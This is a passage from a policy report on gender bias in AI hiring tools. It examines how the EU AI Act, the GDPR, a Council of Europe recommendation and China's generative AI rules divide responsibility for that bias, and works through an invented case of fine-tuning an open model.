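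If the documents do not establish whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The authority runs the test and closely involves the equality body. For the hiring product, this could be a gender-swap test of the finished system or a comparison of its scores for real applicants. The equality body must keep the information it obtains confidential, so it may not be able to tell rejected applicants how the product treated women.

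This access will be of limited use until December 2027, because companies do not have to produce the documents on high-risk hiring systems before then. Civil-society groups have no right of access under Article 77, but they can complain to a market surveillance authority, as any person or organisation can, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. Global Witness could therefore submit its advertising tests as evidence. The AI Office would supervise a system built into a very large online platform such as Facebook.

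### Duties that fall on nobody

The university that published the free dataset is not a provider, a deployer or another party the Act regulates, such as an importer or distributor, so it has no duty under the Act to count the women in its data, examine the labels or write a datasheet. Article 25's requirement for a written agreement does not apply to most tools and components offered to the public under a free, open-source licence. A company that sold datasets might count as a supplier of components, but the article does not mention datasets.

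The vendor must deal with bias in its own copy of the data, but it does not have to tell the university what it found. Another vendor could download the same dataset the next day and would have to find the fault again. Only the university can correct the original, and it may not know that anyone will use its data for hiring.

Nobody has to examine the combined effect of two unrelated products, such as a chatbot that writes applicants' résumés and a product that scores them. The vendor of the scoring product has to examine its own system, but the chatbot company has no Article 10 duty, because helping people write résumés is not on the high-risk list.

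An employer may also use a general chatbot instead of a specialist product to rank applicants. If this changes the chatbot's intended purpose, the employer can become the provider of a new high-risk system and take on the vendor's duties. The chatbot company must then give the employer documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer would have to meet its duties as a provider without the company's help.

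### The case for the delay, and the objections

Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The new dates affect several systems in this report differently.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
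| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

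The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities. They argue that starting on time would have raised companies' costs and made the rules less effective. The argument has some force for Article 10, because without a standard each vendor has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means and risks a fine if the authority disagrees. It is weaker for duties that need no technical standard, such as telling applicants that software is assessing them.

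Civil-society groups objected before the Commission formally published its proposal. In November 2025 more than 120 organisations and trade unions signed an open letter about the wider package of changes to EU digital law, which also affected data protection. They called the package "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They feared it would postpone penalties for dangerous AI systems and let companies exempt themselves in secret.

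The Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register an Annex III system in a public EU database if they decide it poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. This raised fears about secrecy. The final law kept the registration but reduced the information required, so outsiders will at least be able to see that a company has claimed the exemption.

The delay remained, and it may last longer than 16 months for some products. If the vendor launches its product before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. This exemption also covers later copies of the same version. The vendor could keep selling an unchanged version to the logistics firm indefinitely, and the firm would not have to meet the duties in Article 26 either. A version intended for the council would have to comply by August 2030. Few AI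 products stay unchanged for long, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on what authorities count as a significant change.

Discrimination law applies in the meantime, and the Dutch and French rulings on Facebook did not depend on these duties. But until they take effect on the new dates, an applicant who suspects discrimination cannot assume that the vendor has examined and documented its data.

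The amendments' ban on intimate images applies from 2 December 2026 and addresses abuse that mainly affects women. It covers systems made to produce such images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The amendments mention data cleaning as one possible safeguard. Companies that filter their image models' training data for this reason will need to check whether the filters disproportionately remove images of women, as OpenAI found its DALL·E 2 filters did.

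### Permission to use sensitive data

Testing whether a system treats a group unfairly usually requires knowing who belongs to the group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as health and ethnic origin. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the AI Act's original exception to this restriction, in Article 10(5). The exception covered only high-risk systems and, as the IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* explains, applied only to providers.

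The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The lawmakers reasoned that deployers can cause bias through their own actions, and that systems outside the high-risk list can also be biased. The logistics firm can therefore use special categories of data to run its own bias checks on the hiring product, if it meets the conditions. Whether it needs this permission depends on which characteristic it is checking.

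| Information about an applicant | Special category under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| Sex | No |
| Gender identity | Not listed, but a record may reveal health or another special category |
| Sexual orientation | Yes |
| Pregnancy | Yes, as health data |
| Ethnic origin | Yes |

An employer that compares selection rates for women and men does not need Article 4a. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data and must follow the GDPR's other rules, but the restriction on special categories has never applied to this check. The restriction does apply to checks on combined groups, like those in *Gender Shades* and New York's audits, because an employer that wants to know how a product treats Black women has to process ethnic origin as well as sex.

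Gender identity is harder to classify. An applicant who ticks "non-binary" on a form may reveal no special-category data, but a note about a gender transition may reveal medical treatment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection for special-category data also covers information that reveals sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of somebody's partner. A cautious employer would therefore apply the Article 4a conditions to data on transgender applicants.

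Sexual orientation is clearly covered. Suppose the logistics firm wants to know whether the product gives lesbian applicants lower scores. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It could create pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether the applicant volunteers for a lesbian sports club or a different one. If the scores differ, the firm has found a bias without asking anyone about their orientation. If they don't, a proxy in real applicants' wording could still produce a gap, and the firm would have a reason to use real data.

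It would then have to show that the processing is strictly necessary and record why other data were not enough. It would also have to protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), limit and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The firm also may not give any other party access to the sensitive data. This protects applicants, but if the firm finds that lesbian applicants score lower, it cannot send their individual records to the vendor, which is the party that can correct the bias by retraining. The firm could share totals that identify nobody, and the vendor would then have to look for the cause in its own data. Because of the deletion rule, the firm may also have to collect the information again after a software update to see whether the bias has returned.

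As in New York's audits, a single selection can noticeably change a small group's rate. Applicants can also decline to answer, and they may have good reason not to tell a prospective employer about their sexuality.

Article 4a permits these checks but expressly does not require them from deployers or for systems that are not high-risk. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Orrick, makes the same point. The permission does not cover the university that published the dataset or an outside auditor acting on its own behalf. They would need another exception in the GDPR, such as the applicants' explicit consent or the provision for research.

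### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states including Britain and Turkey. On 4 March 2026 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* on equality and AI. The recommendation is not binding, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it and no authority can fine a company for ignoring it. The Committee instead asks governments to change their own laws and report on their progress.

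The recommendation also acknowledges that a system can comply with AI regulation and still discriminate. The vendor in the example might document its data carefully, pass every check under the AI Act and still sell a product that disadvantages women. Much of the recommendation therefore concerns what happens after someone suspects discrimination.

Governments should consider giving equality bodies the right to access information and to test AI systems. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority organises the test, whereas under the recommendation the equality body would have its own right to test. The difference would matter most where outsiders have no access. If Britain adopted this proposal for policing, its equality body could test the face-matching software that the National Physical Laboratory examined for the Home Office, without relying on the Home Office to commission a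 test or publish the results.

The Council of Europe asks governments to give equality bodies the money, people and technical support they need, because a right to test is of little use to a body with no technical staff. Where national law allows, these bodies should be able to bring court cases for victims or in their own name. This could help when no applicant has enough evidence to sue alone.

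A person who alleges discrimination normally has to prove it. Under the recommendation, governments should apply existing rules that shift this burden to the other side, or consider new ones. This applies particularly when a provider or deployer allegedly took no measures to prevent bias, or failed to disclose information it had a duty to disclose.

EU law already shifts the burden of proof in sex-discrimination cases once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the Dutch institute applied this reasoning to Facebook. An applicant rejected by the hiring product would find those facts hard to obtain. A rule based on the absence of preventive measures could help her, because she would not need to reconstruct how the product scored other applicants. The vendor could respond with records of how it examined and tested its data and product, which gives it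 a reason to keep them. But a company with poor records could lose a case even if its product had treated women fairly.

Governments "may assess the possibility" of making providers and deployers strictly liable for discrimination that AI systems cause, which means the victim would not have to show that anyone was careless. The vendor of the hiring product would then be liable if the product unlawfully marked women down because of a proxy in the training data, even if the vendor had taken reasonable care to look for one.

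Under strict liability, the victim would still have to prove the discrimination and its link to the system, which is often the main obstacle. Governments would also have to decide how the vendor and the employer share the cost. The wording is among the weakest in the document, since governments are asked to consider strict liability only "where appropriate".

The language is firmer on participation. Governments "should ensure" that civil society takes an effective and meaningful part in setting AI standards. A standard can settle questions that Article 10 leaves open, such as how a vendor should test for bias and which groups it should compare. If the standards committee accepted their proposals, the people who wrote stereotypes for SHADES or WinoQueer could influence every vendor that followed the standard.

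The recommendation covers slightly more of the supply chain than the AI Act. It recommends that governments ensure everyone engaged in the "lifecycle" of AI systems obeys equality law, which could include a dataset publisher. It also encourages governments to support projects that find and remedy biases in datasets. But the specific duties it proposes, such as impact assessments and records of measures against bias, are again for providers and deployers.

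### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been binding since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires effective measures to prevent discrimination, including by sex, when designing algorithms, selecting training data, generating and optimising models, and providing services. These include the main stages at which bias entered or changed in the OLMo models and the image generators.

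The measures mainly regulate whoever provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They don't give duties to every company that works on a stage they name. If a Chinese chatbot company trains its model on somebody else's dataset, it is responsible for choosing that dataset and for the service built on it. A university that only publishes the data is not a provider under these rules either.

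Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to improve the quality of their training data, including its accuracy, objectivity and diversity. When people label the data, Article 8 requires clear labelling rules, training for the labellers and checks on samples of their work. Regulators can ask a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and its algorithms. But Article 4 gives no measure of discrimination, so a provider cannot tell from it how large a difference between women and men would breach it.

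The two laws also cover different services. A public chatbot that suggested lower salaries to women could breach Article 4 of the Chinese measures. The same general advice would probably not count as a high-risk use under the EU's Act, so the data duties in Article 10 would not apply. The EU's high-risk duties do cover the hiring product, whether or not it uses generative AI, but the Chinese measures may not. They exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so an employer that built its own screening tool and used it only internally could fall outside them.

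## Arguments about how to divide the responsibility

New York City makes employers responsible for having hiring software audited, while the EU's AI Act puts most of the work on the vendor. Several parties usually contribute to a biased result, so it can be hard to say who should answer for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, warned in 1996 that it was eroding accountability for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning and adds that developers now build on models trained by other companies, which many people also helped to make.

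A classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these alone might not have been fatal. Investigators found it hard to blame a single person, although many people involved could have acted differently.

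On most philosophical accounts, people are responsible for a harm only if they helped to cause it, could have known about it and were free to act otherwise. In an AI supply chain, each party can often point to a condition it doesn't meet. The publisher of a dataset did not know that anyone would use it for hiring, the vendor did not make the past hiring decisions recorded in the data, and a small employer had no better product to choose.

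Such excuses are more persuasive if more blame for one party means less for another. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, a paper about lifestyle-related disease, argues that this assumption is common but mistaken. If two assassins independently shoot a mayor, and either bullet would have killed her, each is fully responsible for her death. By the same reasoning, a fault in a vendor's model does not automatically excuse the employer that relied on it.

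### Causing, finding, correcting and compensating

A party can be responsible for causing a bias, for finding it, for correcting it or for compensating the people it harmed. Cooper and colleagues distinguish being accountable, which means answering for a wrong, from being liable, which means paying for it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* separates stopping a harm from repairing its cause.

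A company updates its software for transcribing doctors' speech. The new version is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The transcripts go into patients' records, and another company's model uses those records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some hospitals, the predictions become less accurate.

The transcription company caused the problem but may not know that the sepsis model exists. The company that runs the records system deals with all the other parties, so it may be best placed to find the fault. The hospital can stop the harm by switching off the sepsis model, but only the transcription company can fix its software. A different sepsis model may produce the same errors, since it would read the same transcripts. Patients may seek compensation from the hospital or the sepsis company, because those are the names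 they know.

### How engineers see their own part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that preventing it was the job of someone else in the supply chain. One compared his work to making machines that make pipes, and did not see how he could stop a customer from turning the pipes into gun barrels.

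Another engineer had built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He didn't expect anyone to check its output for bias, and assumed that the next engineer would understand the problem. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". But being closer to the client did not settle who was responsible either. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company was relieved that programme managers kept him away from the people who used his software.

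Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that each team can ignore the details of the others' work. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat the people affected by the software as a detail outside their own part. They found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals, so the interviews show how some engineers reason but can't establish how common each view is.

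### Should upstream developers bear most of it?

The argument for holding dataset developers and model builders mainly responsible is that one correction can reach every user. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that applications inherit the biases of the AI services they rely on. If 1,000 employers use the same biased model, each would have to find the fault separately, whereas the builder could correct it once. The builder also has the training data and can retrain the model. Employers may also be unable to remove some biases themselves, since Yahia and colleagues found that post-training left the internal basis of stereotypes largely intact.

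However, a builder cannot foresee every use. Cobbe and colleagues accept that providers can't properly assess the risks without knowing their customers' varied and changing purposes. A correction that helps in one setting may also do damage in another. For example, training a model to describe women as more capable could make its job references fairer but its care summaries worse.

Builders can still prepare for uses they know are likely. One team in Widder and Nafus's study removed parts of a tool that would have made it too easy to turn face detection (finding a face in a picture) into facial recognition. Anyone could still have trained a recognition model, but it would have taken more work. Similarly, the builder of a general language model could run gender-swap tests on job applications and publish the results, because employers use such models for hiring. This supports a duty to deal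 with foreseeable problems, which is narrower than responsibility for whatever customers do.

### Should deployers bear most of it?

The case for holding deployers responsible starts from the fact that the same model can be harmless in a drafting tool and harmful when an employer ranks candidates with it. The employer chose this use, sees the applicants, decides whom to interview and could do without the software. Munarini thinks organisations should ask whether to use AI at all before working out how to use it ethically.

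Cobbe and colleagues object that deployers often cannot do what this position asks of them. They criticised the draft AI Act because it could make a customer responsible for how a provider had trained and tested an AI service if the customer used it for a purpose the provider had not intended. The customer could not meet those duties without access to the system, while the provider, which had access, would have escaped them. Cobbe and colleagues warned that such rules could shield providers from liability and tempt customers to claim compliance they could not demonstrate. The final Act reduces the problem by requiring the original provider to help the customer, unless the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

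Contracts could partly settle how responsibility is divided. Widder and Nafus suggest that customers should routinely ask suppliers how they obtained their data and whether they properly paid the people who labelled it, just as buyers of physical goods already ask how those goods were made. A contract could require the supplier to provide this information, along with the results of gender-swap tests.

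A large bank or government department might get such terms, but a small employer probably would not. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes a market in which a few companies build the largest models and sometimes supply them on non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility. Changing supplier can mean retraining staff and rebuilding the software that depends on the model. It is therefore reasonable to hold a small employer responsible for choosing to use a product and for checking its own results, but much less reasonable to hold it responsible for a fault it had no way to find.

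### Should liability be joint?

Under joint and several liability, a woman who lost a job offer because of biased training data can claim the full amount from any of the parties liable for the harm, and they settle their shares among themselves. Suppose a court awards her €10,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%. She can collect all of it from the employer, which must then try to recover €7,000 from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, the employer bears that loss, whereas if each party owed only its own share, she would receive only the employer's €3,000.

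This position assumes that the victim is least able to trace the cause. Researchers also struggle to trace it, and evidence on which organisations supply which others is still relatively scarce, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Most proposals for algorithmic accountability assume that some party has the power to control the system, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. Often no party does, which is one reason the many-hands problem has led to arguments for strict liability. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms and would place it on those best able to prevent them.

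A minor contributor could be held liable for someone else's decision. A student who publishes a small dataset might face a claim because an employer, three companies down the supply chain, rejected women. Cobbe and colleagues stress that some parties have no meaningful effect on the outcome, and that those who do are not equally responsible. Under EU data-protection law, several organisations can be jointly responsible for the same processing and must then agree on who does what. Cobbe and colleagues note that this is difficult in an AI supply chain, where companies may not know of each other.

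*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, without reducing the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system. On these criteria, the student would owe little or nothing. But if the victim had to prove what each company knew and controlled, she would again have to trace the cause. A court could avoid this by letting her claim from the employer and applying the criteria only when the employer seeks a contribution from its suppliers.

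### Should public bodies do the testing?

Joint liability helps only people who suspect discrimination and can prove it. Supporters of public testing doubt that companies will produce the evidence, because a company that finds a bias creates work for itself and possibly grounds for a lawsuit. Widder and Nafus's interviews support this doubt. One engineer had no time set aside for responsible AI because nobody had asked him to work on it. Another feared that raising ethical questions would drive away customers. Some teams had contractors write model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits. Cooper and colleagues add that vendors have cited trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

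A public body that finds a bias may not be able to get anyone to correct it. The National Physical Laboratory measured the bias in British police software, but police chiefs raised the threshold and then lowered it again. Tests also go out of date as companies update their models and switch services, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as normal in these supply chains. A vendor could still advertise that it had passed an outdated test.

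Inspectors could respond by testing a sample of products without warning and repeating the tests after major updates. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at each stage of development instead of only at the end, which would also help show where a bias entered. Public findings can also make bias easier to discuss inside companies. Widder and Nafus found that engineers could discuss bias and privacy at work more readily than other harms, and credit this partly to publicity about race and gender disparities in computer vision and to the EU's data-protection law. Public testing can therefore give companies a reason to look for bias, but they would still have to do most of that work themselves.

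### A recruiter fine-tunes an open model

An invented case shows how the four positions work. An engineering company's recruiters download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and change. They fine-tune it on 2,000 past applications, each labelled with whether the company hired the applicant. The company had hired 30% of the 1,600 men and 20% of the 400 women. The recruiters use the model to score new applicants from 0 to 100, and interview everyone who scores at least 80.

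The company runs a gender-swap test before and after fine-tuning, then repeats the experiment with a second open model. The table shows how many points lower, on average, the woman's version of an application scores than the man's.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the company's past hires |
|---|---|---|
| The model the company uses | 1 | 4 |
| The second model | 0 | 2 |

The company's data create a two-point gap in a model that had none. The model the company uses started with a one-point gap. These add up to three points, but the measured gap is four, so the extra point comes from combining the data with that model. A court could split that point equally between the company and the model's developer, but only by convention, because the measurements don't show how to divide it.

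Suppose a woman would have scored 82 without any bias. The developer's bias alone would have lowered her score by one point to 81, and the company's alone by two points to 80, so she would have got an interview in either case. With both, she scores 78 and the company rejects her. Unlike the assassins' bullets, each of which was enough to kill the mayor, neither party's bias was enough on its own to cost the woman her interview. Yet either party could have prevented the rejection by removing its own part of the bias.

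**Upstream responsibility.** If the developer corrected its model so that it behaved like the second one, the gap after fine-tuning would fall from four points to two, and other users would benefit too. But the developer can't change copies already downloaded, and it probably doesn't know that this company has one. The company would have to download the new version and fine-tune it again, and the two points from its own fine-tuning would remain.

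**Deployer responsibility.** The company chose past hiring decisions as the labels. It could instead use the results of a skills test, if it has them and they are fair to women. If that switch removed the effect of the company's data, the gap would fall to one point. The objection that deployers can't see or change the model is much weaker here, because the company became a builder too when it fine-tuned the model. It could test its copy before using it on anyone. It may still be unable to learn why the original model had a gap, since developers often release a model's parameters without its training data.

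Under joint liability, the woman could claim full compensation from the company without tracing the source of the extra point, though she would still have to prove discrimination. The company might then recover little from a developer that gave the model away under a licence disclaiming liability. That result seems fair judged by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The company's data added more to the gap than the original model did, a simple test would have revealed the gap, and only the company decided to use the scores for hiring.

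A regulator that tested the original model would have found a one-point gap and might have accepted it. The four-point gap exists only in the company's private copy, which the regulator would not know about unless the company had to register it or an applicant complained.

The company could at least warn the model's other users. Widder and Nafus suggest documentation that is passed along with a model and that each later user can add to. The company could record that the original model marked women down by one point on engineering applications, and that fine-tuning on past hires widened the gap. But it may prefer not to, because a rejected applicant could use the record against it.

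If the company had used a closed model on the developer's own servers, more of the responsibility for finding and correcting the gap would belong to the developer, although the company would still have chosen the labels and rejected the woman. Brown (2023) argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that responsibility for a model's harms should depend partly on how the developer releases it, including whether it is open source. A developer that hosts the model can ask customers what they use it for, refuse to fine-tune it for hiring, or correct the fault for every customer at once. It can also introduce a new bias through an update that the company doesn't know about and can't reverse.
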